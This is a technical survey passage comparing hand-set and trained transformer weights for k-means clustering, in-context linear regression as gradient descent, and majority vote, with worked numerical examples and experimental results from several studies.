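Linear attention could replace the limiting softmax when the base model computes its means, because the two agree if all scores are 0 or 1. They differ when a point is tied between centers or a cluster is empty. With points at 0, 2 and 4 and centers at 0 and 4, linear attention would count the tied point as half a member of each cluster and move the centers to 2/3 and 10/3, whereas the limiting softmax leaves that point out. For an empty cluster, linear attention would divide zero by zero.

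Some conclusions do not depend on the design. An ordinary softmax cannot give an outlier exactly zero weight, except through rounding. The softmax of negative squared distances gives the EM probabilities for equal mixing weights in any network, including a trained one.

Clarkson and colleagues derived their variants with hand-set weights, and their tests on the OpenML datasets compare the resulting algorithms with one another, so these results do not show whether a trained network uses its components in these ways. Researchers could test this by training the base architecture, replacing one type of attention, and checking whether the clustering changes as the construction predicts.

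## What the same architecture learns when it is trained to cluster

Clarkson and colleagues also trained the k-means transformer from random weights. Each training example was a clustering problem with its own points and clusters. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model reached much lower k-means objectives than Lloyd's algorithm, but it did worse on real data. Its weights only partly resemble the hand-set ones. Park and colleagues then trained 3,000 more models to study when such training works.

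### The training problems and the loss

Clarkson and colleagues trained a single layer with γ = 1 and no constraints on the values in its twelve matrices. Their main model handles 32-dimensional points and ten clusters, so each matrix is 42 by 42 and the layer has 21,168 trainable parameters.

Each problem consisted of 512 points sampled from a mixture of ten Gaussians, with random centers, random cluster sizes, and a random spread for each cluster in each dimension. The points were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 in every dimension, and ten of them, chosen at random, served as the starting centers. Training took 10,000 steps with 32 new problems each, or 320,000 in total.

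The exact k-means objective is awkward to train on. It has a kink wherever a point switches from one center to another, and a center without points gets no signal about where to move. Clarkson and colleagues therefore replaced each point's smallest squared distance with a weighted average of its squared distances to all the centers:

L̃ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖², where wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²/λ) / Σₗ exp(−‖xᵢ − cₗ‖²/λ)

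Here c₁, …, cₖ are the centers the layer outputs. An average is never below the smallest value, so the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the true objective. The two become equal as λ goes to zero.

If λ is too large, the smoothed loss is lower for useless answers than for good ones. In the running example, rescaled to the points 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the best grouping has centers at 1/6 and 1. With λ = 1, its smoothed loss is 0.96. Putting both centers at the overall mean, 0.375, separates nothing but lowers the loss to 0.61. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.10 for the best grouping and 0.61 for the centers at the mean.

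In the experiments too, models trained on six clusters in four dimensions could not match one round of Lloyd's algorithm with λ = 1 or 0.25, but clearly beat it with λ = 0.14 or 0.1. In 32 dimensions all four values worked, because squared distances there are larger relative to λ. Clarkson and colleagues used λ = 0.1 from then on.

### A 23% lower objective on new Gaussian mixtures

On 320 new problems from the same generator, the trained layer and Lloyd's algorithm started from the same centers and ran for 20 steps each. The average natural logarithm of the k-means objective was 5.0052 for the trained layer and 5.2636 for Lloyd's algorithm. The difference of 0.2584 means that the layer's objective was typically about 23% lower, since e^(−0.2584) ≈ 0.77.

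The same weights that beat Lloyd's algorithm on problems with 512 points also beat it on problems with as few as 128 and as many as 2,048.

Much of the lead may come from bad starting centers. If all ten clusters were equally large, ten random points would all come from different clusters only about once in 2,800 tries, and on average 3.5 clusters would have no starting center. From such a start, Lloyd's algorithm often ends with two centers splitting one cluster while a single center covers two others.

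A standard remedy is k-means++, which picks starting centers one at a time and favors points far from those already picked. With these starts, the average for Lloyd's algorithm fell below 5.0, roughly what the trained layer had achieved from random starts. The layer also improved, to about 4.85, although it had not been trained on such starts. Its advantage over Lloyd's algorithm shrank from 23% to at most about 14%.

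### How a trained layer can beat Lloyd's algorithm

The training loss depends only on how well the output centers fit the points, so any rule that fits them better than Lloyd's algorithm gets a lower loss. If the loss had instead measured the distance between the layer's centers and those of Lloyd's algorithm, an exact copy of the algorithm would have been the best possible result.

Lloyd's algorithm can be improved on because the mean is the best position for a center only if no point changes clusters. In the running example, with points at 0, 1, 4 and 10 and centers at 0 and 1, Lloyd's algorithm moves the second center from 1 to 5, which gives an objective of 27. If a layer moved every center twice as far, the second center would land on 9 and the objective would be 18. The point 4 would then be closer to the first center, and one ordinary round of Lloyd's algorithm would reach the best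 grouping, with an objective of about 8.67, whereas Lloyd's algorithm on its own stops at 18.5.

Doubling every move does not always help. With starting centers at 0 and 10, Lloyd's algorithm finds the best grouping in one round, whereas the doubled move sends the first center past 5/3 to 10/3 and gives an objective of 17. Whether overshooting helps depends on which starts are common. A rule written in advance for all data cannot take this into account, but training on 320,000 problems of one kind can adjust the weights to the starts common in those problems. The example shows only that such gains are possible, and nobody has shown that the trained layer overshoots.

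### Data unlike the training problems

If the trained layer's advantage comes from fitting one kind of problem, it should shrink or disappear on other kinds. Clarkson and colleagues tested this with mixtures of four other distributions, using the model they had trained on Gaussians. The last column converts the difference in average log objective into a percentage:

| Distribution | Starting centers | Lloyd's algorithm | Trained layer | Objective compared with Lloyd's algorithm |
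|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 6.3430 | 5.2636 | 5.0052 | 23% lower |
| Log-normal | 6.2965 | 5.2406 | 5.0026 | 21% lower |
| Gumbel | 6.2408 | 5.2557 | 5.0723 | 17% lower |
| Laplace | 6.0447 | 5.1014 | 4.9505 | 14% lower |
| Cauchy | 3.4078 | 3.2528 | 3.3443 | 10% higher |

The Cauchy distribution produces extreme outliers. When the data are rescaled to between 0 and 1, a few outliers take up most of the range and the remaining points are crowded together. This does not affect Lloyd's algorithm, but it makes the softmax of a layer with fixed weights less sharp.

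Park and colleagues trained models on Gaussian mixtures with round clusters of equal size, then tested them on clusters that were unequal in size, stretched, half as wide or twice as wide. These moderate changes did little harm. After 20 steps the trained models were ahead in every case, although they were slightly behind at first on the wider clusters.

The Gaussian-trained model did less well on real data. Clarkson and colleagues ran it for ten steps on 15 OpenML datasets, using at most 1,024 points and 32 dimensions in each trial. It improved on the starting centers every time but did worse than Lloyd's algorithm on all 15 datasets. They report the gap as 1 to 7% of the log objective, which makes it look smaller than it is. On the objective itself, the model was about 7% worse on gina-agnostic, where it came closest, and about 43% worse on pc3.

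Clarkson and colleagues describe the trained model as "a generalizable clustering algorithm that surpasses Lloyd's algorithm". That is accurate for mixtures that resemble the training problems, but the OpenML results favor Lloyd's algorithm for unfamiliar data sets.

### Training without the label slots

The hand-set model needs room in each token for a cluster number. To test whether a trained model also benefits from that room, Clarkson and colleagues trained a version whose tokens contain only positions. Its objective was about 10% higher than that of Lloyd's algorithm, with an average log objective of about 5.35 compared with 5.25.

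One likely reason is that the centers can no longer divide the points among themselves. A center without a numbered label can still attend to nearby points and move to their weighted mean, but two centers that start close together attend to nearly the same points and move to nearly the same place. Labels prevent this because each point can record which center is nearest, and the other center can then leave that point out of its mean.

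The comparison does not completely isolate this effect, because removing the slots also shrinks each matrix from 42 by 42 to 32 by 32, leaving the layer with 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 21,168. Park and colleagues found the same disadvantage in their own models but note that no theory yet shows the slots are necessary.

### Learned and hand-set weights

Clarkson and colleagues compared the trained matrices with the hand-set ones. For the queries and keys, they used the product QᵀK, because rotating both together changes Q and K but not their product or what the model does. In the table, P and R again stand for the matrices that keep a token's position and its cluster number.

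| Attention operation | Learned QᵀK | Learned V |
|---|---|---|
| From points to centers | Similar diagonal form | Different from R |
| Among points | Similar diagonal form | Close to P instead of −R |
| From centers to points | Much more diffuse | Similar to P |
| Among centers | Similar diagonal form | Similar to −P |

In the trained model, points and centers both attend mostly to themselves, as in the hand-set model. The attention from points to centers also looks roughly right. But the centers distribute their attention over the points in a clearly different way, and Clarkson and colleagues conclude that the trained model does not update its centers the way Lloyd's algorithm does.

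Most of the learned attention falls on a few tokens, even though γ is only 1. Training can achieve this by enlarging the entries of Q and K.

In the hand-set model, the self-attention among points erases old labels. The trained version doesn't match because the layer runs only once per problem and all labels start at zero, which leaves nothing to erase. The columns of V that act on the old labels are always multiplied by zero, so their values cannot affect the loss and training does not push them toward −R.

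The matches also need some caution. For distance-based attention, QᵀK does not determine the scores completely, because

−‖Qx − Kz‖² = −‖Qx‖² + 2xᵀQᵀKz − ‖Kz‖²

The term ‖Qx‖² is the same for every key, so it does not affect the softmax, but ‖Kz‖² differs between keys. In one dimension, Q = K = 1 and Q = ½, K = 2 have the same product. But for a point at 4 and centers at 1 and 4, the first pair gives scores of −9 and 0, so the model picks the center at 4. The second pair gives 0 and −36, so the model picks the center at 1. A full comparison would have to include KᵀK or rely on the attention weights.

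These comparisons show a difference but do not identify the algorithm the trained models run, and Park and colleagues say they do not know what it is. They suggest measuring how closely the models' outputs match those of known algorithms, as other researchers have done for transformers trained on regression, but leave this for future work.

### Why the trained layer cannot simply be stacked

Park and colleagues stacked trained layers the way the hand-set ones are stacked, passing the output tokens straight into another copy of the layer. The objective improved in the first step and then diverged, whether they used one-hot labels, binary labels or no labels.

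Repeated steps worked only when a program rebuilt the tokens between steps. The program keeps only the new center positions from the output. It combines them with fresh cluster numbers, restores the original points, and resets all their labels to zero. Clarkson and colleagues also used this procedure for their 20-step results.

The failure follows from the way both groups trained their models. The loss depends only on the positions of the centers after one step, so training does not constrain what the layer leaves in the rest of the tokens, including the positions of the points. In the model that Clarkson and colleagues examined, the value matrix for self-attention among points is close to P. If it were exactly P and each point attended only to itself, every layer would double the point's position by adding it to itself. Twenty layers would multiply it by about a million, unless other weights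 compensated.

Training has therefore produced a rule for a single step, and ordinary code repeats it. Neither group trained a stack of layers to run the whole algorithm in one forward pass, which is the case covered by the theorem for the hand-set weights. Park and colleagues leave open whether training on several steps at once would give a better model. Such training would at least penalize a layer for producing tokens that the next layer can't use.

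### Why binary labels can slow training down

Park and colleagues trained models with one-hot labels, binary labels and no labels, in 300 configurations with ten random seeds each. With four-dimensional points, models with binary labels needed more training steps than those with one-hot labels, though with six clusters both eventually performed about equally well. With more clusters, the models with binary labels fell further behind and sometimes performed worse than the models without labels. In 32 dimensions, the difference between the two label types largely disappeared.

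Park and colleagues explain this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed loss. This constant is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the weights. If it is large, the loss can be very steep, and the standard guarantees for gradient-based training become weaker.

One thing that raises the bound is the length of the center tokens, because longer tokens make the attention scores more sensitive to small changes in the weights. A one-hot label adds 1 to a token's squared length however many clusters there are, whereas a binary label can add up to ⌈log₂ k⌉. The bound includes the factor

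exp(γD/√w)

where D is the largest possible squared length of a center token and w is the token's width. With six clusters and γ = 1, its values are

| Dimensions | One-hot labels | Binary labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 211 | 371 | 1.8 |

The theory thus ranks the two kinds of label correctly, and the ratio moves toward 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The theory is less convincing as a general account of how hard training is. The factor is 26 to 43 times as large in 32 dimensions as in four, yet Park and colleagues saw no clear harm from adding dimensions. An upper bound can be far above the true value, and the guarantees apply to plain gradient descent with shrinking steps, whereas the experiments used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

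The bound also grows as λ shrinks, which again matches the experiments. A smaller λ made training slower but led to better clusterings, because the smoothed loss was closer to the real objective. The bound depends exponentially on γ, which is another reason to train with γ = 1 rather than the large values that make the hand-set weights accurate.

Shorter tokens reduce the computation per step, which a count of steps leaves out. With 16 dimensions and 16 clusters, the binary version was still slower when measured by training time. With 32 dimensions and 25 clusters, it was ahead at first. In one set of ten runs at this larger setting, three runs with one-hot labels hit numerical errors and did not recover. The errors disappeared when Park and colleagues limited the size of the gradients, a common precaution that they had left out to show how easy the training was.

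### The failure on Cauchy mixtures

Training on Cauchy mixtures failed in every configuration Park and colleagues tried. The training loss settled quickly, but on new Cauchy problems the models did much worse than a single round of Lloyd's algorithm. When run for several steps, they diverged on all five distributions. Models trained on the other four distributions remained stable on Cauchy problems but were not competitive with Lloyd's algorithm.

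Park and colleagues call the cause an open question. They mainly suspect that outliers make the smoothed loss a poor substitute for the k-means objective. When they varied the weights around a trained model, the gap between the two was at most 0.5 for Gaussian mixtures but exceeded 5 for Cauchy mixtures.

Rescaling the data may contribute. In the tests by Clarkson and colleagues, the average log objective at the starting centers corresponds to a squared distance of about 1.1 per point for Gaussian mixtures and 0.06 for Cauchy mixtures. With λ = 0.1, typical distances are therefore large compared with λ for Gaussian mixtures and small for Cauchy mixtures. When they are small, the smoothed loss can favor placing all the centers at the same point, as in the example with λ = 1. If so, a smaller λ or a rescaling that ignores outliers should help. Park and colleagues report neither test for Cauchy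 mixtures.

### Training that stores the clusters in the weights

In both studies, every training problem had its own clusters, so the weights could not store the centers' locations. *Attention-based clustering* (Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion, 2025) instead analyzes a case in which every input comes from the same two clusters. The trained weights themselves can then end up as the cluster centers.

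Their data comes from two equally common Gaussian clusters whose true centers, μ₀* and μ₁*, have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The model has two attention heads, meaning two attention operations side by side whose outputs are added. Each head has a single trainable vector, μ₀ or μ₁, which serves as both its query and its key matrix. The values are the points themselves, and there is no softmax or residual connection. For a point x, a head with vector μ outputs

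(2a/n) Σₖ (x · μ)(μ · xₖ) xₖ

where x₁, …, xₙ are the input points and a is a constant.

Suppose there is no noise, so that two of four points are at (1, 0) and two are at (0, 1). Let a = 1 and the heads' vectors equal the true centers. For a point at (1, 0), the first head gives a score of 1 to both points at (1, 0) and 0 to the others. It outputs (2/4) · 2 · (1, 0) = (1, 0), the center of the point's own cluster. The second head outputs zero, because (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0.

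The loss is the average squared distance between each point and the layer's output for it, so training needs no labels here either. Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the expected loss makes the heads' vectors converge to the true centers, up to a change of sign. The sign does not matter because μ appears twice in the formula.

The theorem requires each head's vector to start at a right angle to the other head's vector and to the other cluster's center, which nobody can arrange without already knowing something about the centers. The condition matters because other vectors can give the same loss as the true centers. If the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the layer's output depends only on the plane they span. In the noise-free example, the vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 produce the same outputs as the true centers.

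Maulen-Soto and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding a penalty for points that align with both heads. In the noise-free example, this penalty is 0 for the true centers and ¼ for the rotated vectors. In their experiments, training with a suitable penalty strength recovered the centers from random starts, and a version with three clusters and three heads also worked. Too strong a penalty outweighed the original loss and made the result worse, particularly with noisy data.

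Even with the true centers in its weights, many input points and the best value of a, the layer projects each point onto the plane that contains the two centers instead of sorting the points into clusters. The projection removes the noise perpendicular to the plane but keeps the noise within it. The loss is then σ²(d − 2), where σ² is the variance in each direction, compared with σ²d for a method that always returns the correct center. In two dimensions, the layer would return every point unchanged and have a loss of zero. The lower loss does not show better clustering, because the loss does not require the layer to return the same center for every point in a cluster. The k-means transformer cannot lower its loss this way, because it can output only k centers for all the points.

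Stored centers are useless once each input has different ones. For this case, Maulen-Soto and colleagues consider a layer with d heads whose vectors are all at right angles. The vectors then cancel out of the formula, which becomes

(2a/n) Σₖ (x · xₖ) xₖ

The layer has no trained vectors left and takes all its information about the clusters from the input, as the k-means transformer does. Its outputs are approximate, but for a suitable value of a, their average over a cluster's points is the true center.

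The models that Clarkson and colleagues trained lie between these extremes. Their inputs share no centers, so the layer has to work them out from the points. But the inputs share a typical scale, a way of choosing the starting centers and a fixed number of clusters, and training can build these into the weights. That would explain the lead on familiar mixtures and the losses on real data.

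## Gradient descent and majority vote: two other constructions compared with training

Training did not reproduce the hand-set clustering weights, but it has come much closer to a construction for linear regression. Averaging the trained and hand-set regression weights produced a model that worked just as well. The construction for majority voting is even simpler, yet in one experiment every model trained with ordinary softmax learned a different attention pattern from the construction's.

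### One attention layer as one gradient step

In the regression task, the input is a list of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q. Each label is yᵢ = w · xᵢ, where w is a hidden vector that changes from input to input. The model has to infer w from the examples and predict w · x_q. Researchers use this task as a small stand-in for in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

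Gradient descent solves the task gradually. It starts with a guess for w and reduces the average squared error by repeating

w ← w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

This is close to attention, with scores xᵢ · x_q and values yᵢ. The only difference is that attention applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) therefore remove the softmax in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and multiply each value by its raw score. They call this linear self-attention. Unlike the linear attention in soft k-means, it does not divide by the sum of the scores.

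The example tokens are [xᵢ; yᵢ] and the query token is [x_q; 0]. Q and K keep the input and set the label to zero, V returns the label with its sign reversed, and a last matrix multiplies the result by η/N. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), so that w = 2, and the query 3, whose correct label is 6. With η = 0.2, η/N is 0.1:

| Token before | Scores with the two examples | Sum of score × value | Times 0.1 | Token after |
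|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1; 2) | 1, 2 | −2 − 8 = −10 | −1 | (1; 1) |
| (2; 4) | 2, 4 | −4 − 16 = −20 | −2 | (2; 2) |
| (3; 0) | 3, 6 | −6 − 24 = −30 | −3 | (3; −3) |

Reversing the sign of the query's last entry gives a prediction of 3. This matches gradient descent, whose first step gives w = 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1.

The labels of the examples have also changed, from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain with w = 1. A second layer with the same weights therefore takes a second gradient step. The prediction rises to 4.5, and a third layer raises it to 5.25. Unlike the k-means transformer, this construction needs no erasing, because gradient descent and the residual connection both add to what is already there.

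The query token must not supply information to the other tokens or to itself. Including it would be harmless in the first layer, where its label is 0, but in the second layer its −3 would count as a label and lower the prediction to 1.8.

### How closely a trained layer matched

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, drawing new problems at every training step. The construction has one free parameter, η, which they set to the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 problems. They then compared the trained layer with the construction on another 10,000.

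The losses were identical, and the predictions and their derivatives with respect to the query were nearly the same. Each model's prediction is linear in the query, so its derivative equals the vector w that the model has inferred from the examples.

Different algorithms can produce similar predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After they corrected for a scale factor that has no effect on the output, the trained matrices looked like the hand-set ones, and the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. When they made the inputs larger than in training, both models got worse by the same amount. This is evidence of gradient descent, because a step size tuned for small inputs is too large for large ones, whereas exact least squares would still have worked. They also applied the layer 50 times in a row, though it was trained for a single use. Both models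 diverged with full updates, but both steadily reduced the loss when every update was 25% smaller.

Larger models matched less well. Two layers with shared weights did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them much better. It also changes the inputs in every layer:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

where the columns of X are the example inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs are most spread out. If XXᵀ has the values 4 and 1 along two directions, a γ of 0.1 multiplies the inputs by 0.6 and 0.9, and the values become 1.44 and 0.81. Gradient descent works faster when they are nearly equal.

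For five layers with separate weights, GD++ needed its own η and γ in each layer, ten tuned numbers in all. Its predictions then matched the trained transformer's almost perfectly, but averaging the weights no longer worked reliably. This match is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, where the construction was fixed in advance except for one number. A single layer with softmax could not match even one gradient step. Two softmax heads can approximate one, because subtracting one head from the other removes most of the unwanted constant that the exponential adds to small scores.

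### What training converges to

Two groups then worked out mathematically what a single linear layer should learn. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found the weights with the lowest possible expected loss when the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Λ and the hidden w is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The layer's prediction is then

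x_q · A (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where A = [(1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I]⁻¹

and tr Λ is the sum of the variances. If the inputs have variance 1 in all d directions, A is N/(N + d + 1) times the identity matrix. The best layer then takes one plain gradient step, with a learning rate of 10/21 ≈ 0.48 for ten examples in ten dimensions. The rate approaches 1 as the number of examples grows and the sample becomes more reliable.

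If the variances differ, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, in which a matrix A rescales the gradient. With variances of 4 and 1 and many examples, a plain step would make the first component of w four times too large relative to the second. A corrects this because it is close to a matrix with ¼ and 1 on its diagonal.

Training may not find weights even if they minimize the loss. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, does reach these weights. Their proof assumes small starting weights with zeros in the same blocks as the construction. These blocks stay zero throughout, so training only has to find A and a scale factor. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that one gradient step is optimal, also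 in the single-layer case.

For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, correspond to several preconditioned steps, and that one of them corresponds to GD++ when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. In experiments with three layers, they found weights of this form with a loss close to zero, but their theorems do not rule out better weights elsewhere.

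The matrix A is part of the weights, so it cannot adapt to new data. Zhang and colleagues showed that multiplying all inputs by c makes the prediction about c² times the correct answer, so doubling the inputs makes the prediction about four times what it should be. Least squares would still give the correct answer. Training on inputs with varying covariance does not solve the problem. In one example they worked out, the prediction was on average a third of the correct value.

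They also trained larger models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. These tolerated moderate changes in the inputs but failed to match least squares when the variance was nine times as large as in training, even when training had included varied covariances.

### Regression outside the training distribution

Such failures have become the main evidence against the gradient-descent account of larger models. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional problems whose inputs all lay in a 10-dimensional subspace. The models failed on inputs from the full space, but least squares did not. Restricting the hidden vectors w instead of the inputs gave similar results. Even on inputs like those in training, the transformers' error leveled off orders of magnitude above that of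 least squares.

Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain the models' behavior. The subspace test is evidence against least squares and plain gradient descent, but preconditioned gradient descent could fail it too. If no training input points in some direction, training doesn't constrain the part of A that acts on that direction.

A test with unfamiliar labels avoids this ambiguity. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. It did badly on labels from new distributions, even though the inputs had the same spectrum as in training. A stored preconditioner cannot explain this, because predictions from gradient descent started at zero scale in proportion to the labels. Multiplying every label by ten multiplies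 the prediction by ten, whatever A is.

Precision is another problem. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the mean squared error of transformers stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. They attributed this partly to the models' difficulty in learning to multiply two numbers precisely.

Inputs designed to cause errors also distinguish transformers from least squares, since the two should share weaknesses if they run the same algorithm. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that inputs that mislead least squares often mislead transformers too, but inputs designed against transformers transfer less well to least squares.

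Other work proposes known algorithms other than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares the predictions from successive layers with those of faster methods that use the curvature of the loss. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents hand-set weights that compute the least-squares answer directly, and calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". A related construction from November 2026 does the same computation with masked linear attention, in which tokens receive information only from earlier ones. Because several constructions solve the same task, good predictions alone cannot show which of them a trained model uses, if any.

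### Pretrained language models

Language models learn from text, not from millions of regression problems. But the von Oswald abstract opens by discussing in-context learning in general, and an Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, complains that this opening led the post's author to expect an explanation of how GPT learns in context.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights of any pretrained language model do so on every well-defined task. The construction proves only the first claim, and training a model on regression problems does not establish the second.

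They also argue that the construction looks unlike real weights. At the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero, far more than are close to zero in the real model. This argument is weak by itself, because rotating queries and keys together fills in the zeros without changing any score. Their objection to the factor η/N is harder to dismiss, because the factor depends on the number of examples, which isn't known when the weights are set. Softmax attention would divide by that number automatically, but the construction omits the softmax.

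Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Across ten orderings of eight examples, LLaMa's output probabilities varied more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when fine-tuning processed the examples one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, though a model that performed gradient descent only roughly could also be sensitive to order.

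Finally, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa up to eight examples from four text-classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Prompting was usually more accurate, and the two methods made different words likely. On a news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

### What defenders can reply

Von Oswald and colleagues propose that a transformer's activations contain a much smaller model, which the layers improve by gradient descent. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so most of the LLaMa comparison tests a different claim. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, as a substitute for the smaller model, and again found a gap. But they acknowledge that they could not search all the possible submodels, and that their universal version of the hypothesis may be too strong.

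Von Oswald and colleagues had limited their claim from the start, expecting their results to explain "a limited part of a complex process" and noting that they had studied only small transformers and simple regression problems. They also addressed two of the less realistic assumptions. In the construction, each token contains both an input and its label, while in text the two would usually be separate. They trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, and its loss matched that of one gradient descent step. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighboring token, which suggests it had learned to copy labels next to their inputs. For curved functions, they showed that a feed-forward block can first transform the inputs, after which attention performs gradient descent on the transformed values.

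Ahn and colleagues defend the simplified setting by citing evidence that linear transformers trained on regression reproduce several distinctive features of how practical transformers train. This evidence supports using linear transformers to study training, but it does not show that the two kinds of model learn the same algorithm.

Theorists are still extending the account. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, extends it to classification with softmax attention, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends it to logistic regression. The evidence for gradient descent is strong for a single linear layer and good for small stacks of linear layers, if the preconditioner and GD++ count as gradient descent. For pretrained language models, gradient descent remains a hypothesis.

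### The construction for majority vote

Majority is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) used it to prove that averaging hard attention can solve tasks that unique hard attention cannot.

The majority-vote construction sets all query and key weights to zero. Every score is then 0, so attention is uniform and each token receives the average of all tokens. With one-hot tokens, this average contains the fractions of 0s and 1s, which are 0.4 and 0.6 for the string 10110.

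The model then checks whether the fraction of 1s is above one half. The version for a standard transformer forms the pair (0.6 − 0.4, 0) = (0.2, 0), which layer normalization turns into (1, −1). Any lead for the 1s, however small, gives this same pair, so a linear classifier can recognize it. The construction also works with ordinary softmax, because equal scores give equal weights at any γ.

Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on the task and found that models without positional encodings worked best on strings longer than those in training. This showed that training can find a solution, but they did not check whether that solution matched their own construction.

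### What training finds instead

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 made that comparison. The model applied one attention head, averaged all the tokens, and passed the result to a linear classifier. It had no position codes, feed-forward block, normalization or residual connection. In the smallest version each token was a single number, so the attention pattern depended only on two scores, one between tokens with equal values and one between tokens with different values. The construction corresponds to the case where these scores are equal.

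With ordinary softmax and the Adam optimizer, all ten training runs ended with scores of about 0.55 and −0.55, a gap of 1.10. Each token therefore gave tokens of its own kind about e^1.1 ≈ 3 times as much weight as it gave other tokens. The models were trained only on strings of length 11 but classified strings of length 301 with 100% accuracy. Plain stochastic gradient descent did no better than chance at this size.

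The trained pattern gives the right answer because it moves the average further from one half on the same side. If 60% of the tokens are 1s, each 1 puts 82% of its attention on 1s and each 0 puts 33% there. The average attention on 1s across all tokens is then 0.6 · 0.82 + 0.4 · 0.33 ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.60 for uniform attention.

The forum post leaves open why the gap settles at 1.10, but a short calculation suggests an answer. Suppose tokens of the same kind get r times as much weight as the others. Near a tie, this multiplies the distance of the average from one half by

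(r² + 4r − 1) / (r + 1)²

The factor is 1 for uniform attention, where r = 1, and returns to 1 when r is very large and each token attends only to its own kind. It peaks at 1.25 when r = 3, a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Close votes are the hardest cases, so a loss that rewards confident correct answers should favor exactly this gap.

Training was less reliable with the limiting softmax. Five of ten runs succeeded on strings of odd length, and about nine of ten did with more data. In the successful runs, attention again favored tokens of the same kind. Attention is uniform here only if the two scores are exactly equal, and any positive gap makes each token attend only to its own kind. Both patterns solve the task because the average is still the fraction of 1s, but training is very unlikely to make the scores exactly equal.

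### How tied votes changed the outcome

Strings of even length can contain equally many 0s and 1s. The experiment labeled these ties 0 and varied how often they appeared in training:

| Training strings | Ties | Labels balanced? | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | Yes | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | No | 70.9% |
| Even length, ties removed | 0% | Yes | 95.8% |
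| Even length, ties added | 30% | Yes | 54.5% |
| Even length, ties removed | 0% | No | 95.8% |

The ties caused the drop, since neither even length nor unbalanced labels caused one without them. The forum post's explanation is that undefined inputs disrupt how the model learns the attention pattern. A tie gives no signal about the gap, because the average is one half regardless of the gap.

In the original theorem, Merrill and colleagues require strictly more 1s than 0s, so the correct label for a tie is 0. Their construction handles ties through layer normalization, which this model lacks. Without it, the classifier has to set its threshold for the fraction of 1s between a tie and the narrowest win, which at length 12 means between 0.5 and 0.583. A threshold of 0.54 would classify every string of that length correctly, but at length 301 it would wrongly reject about 42% of random strings,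 those with more 1s than 0s but not enough to reach 0.54. If the accuracy figures come from longer strings than those in training, a misplaced threshold could explain much of the drop even if the attention pattern was sound.

### When training recovers a construction

A single linear attention layer can compute only a narrow range of predictions for regression, and exactly one of them minimizes squared error. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, that prediction is a plain gradient step, so successful training has to arrive at the construction. When the variances are unequal, the best prediction includes a preconditioner. With a second layer, training finds weights that predict better than two plain gradient steps.

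The majority construction has no such advantage over the alternatives. Uniform attention gives the correct answer, but so do many other patterns, and a gap of 1.10 separates close votes more clearly than uniform attention does. The trained clustering layer is similar, because its loss rewards centers that fit better than those of Lloyd's algorithm.

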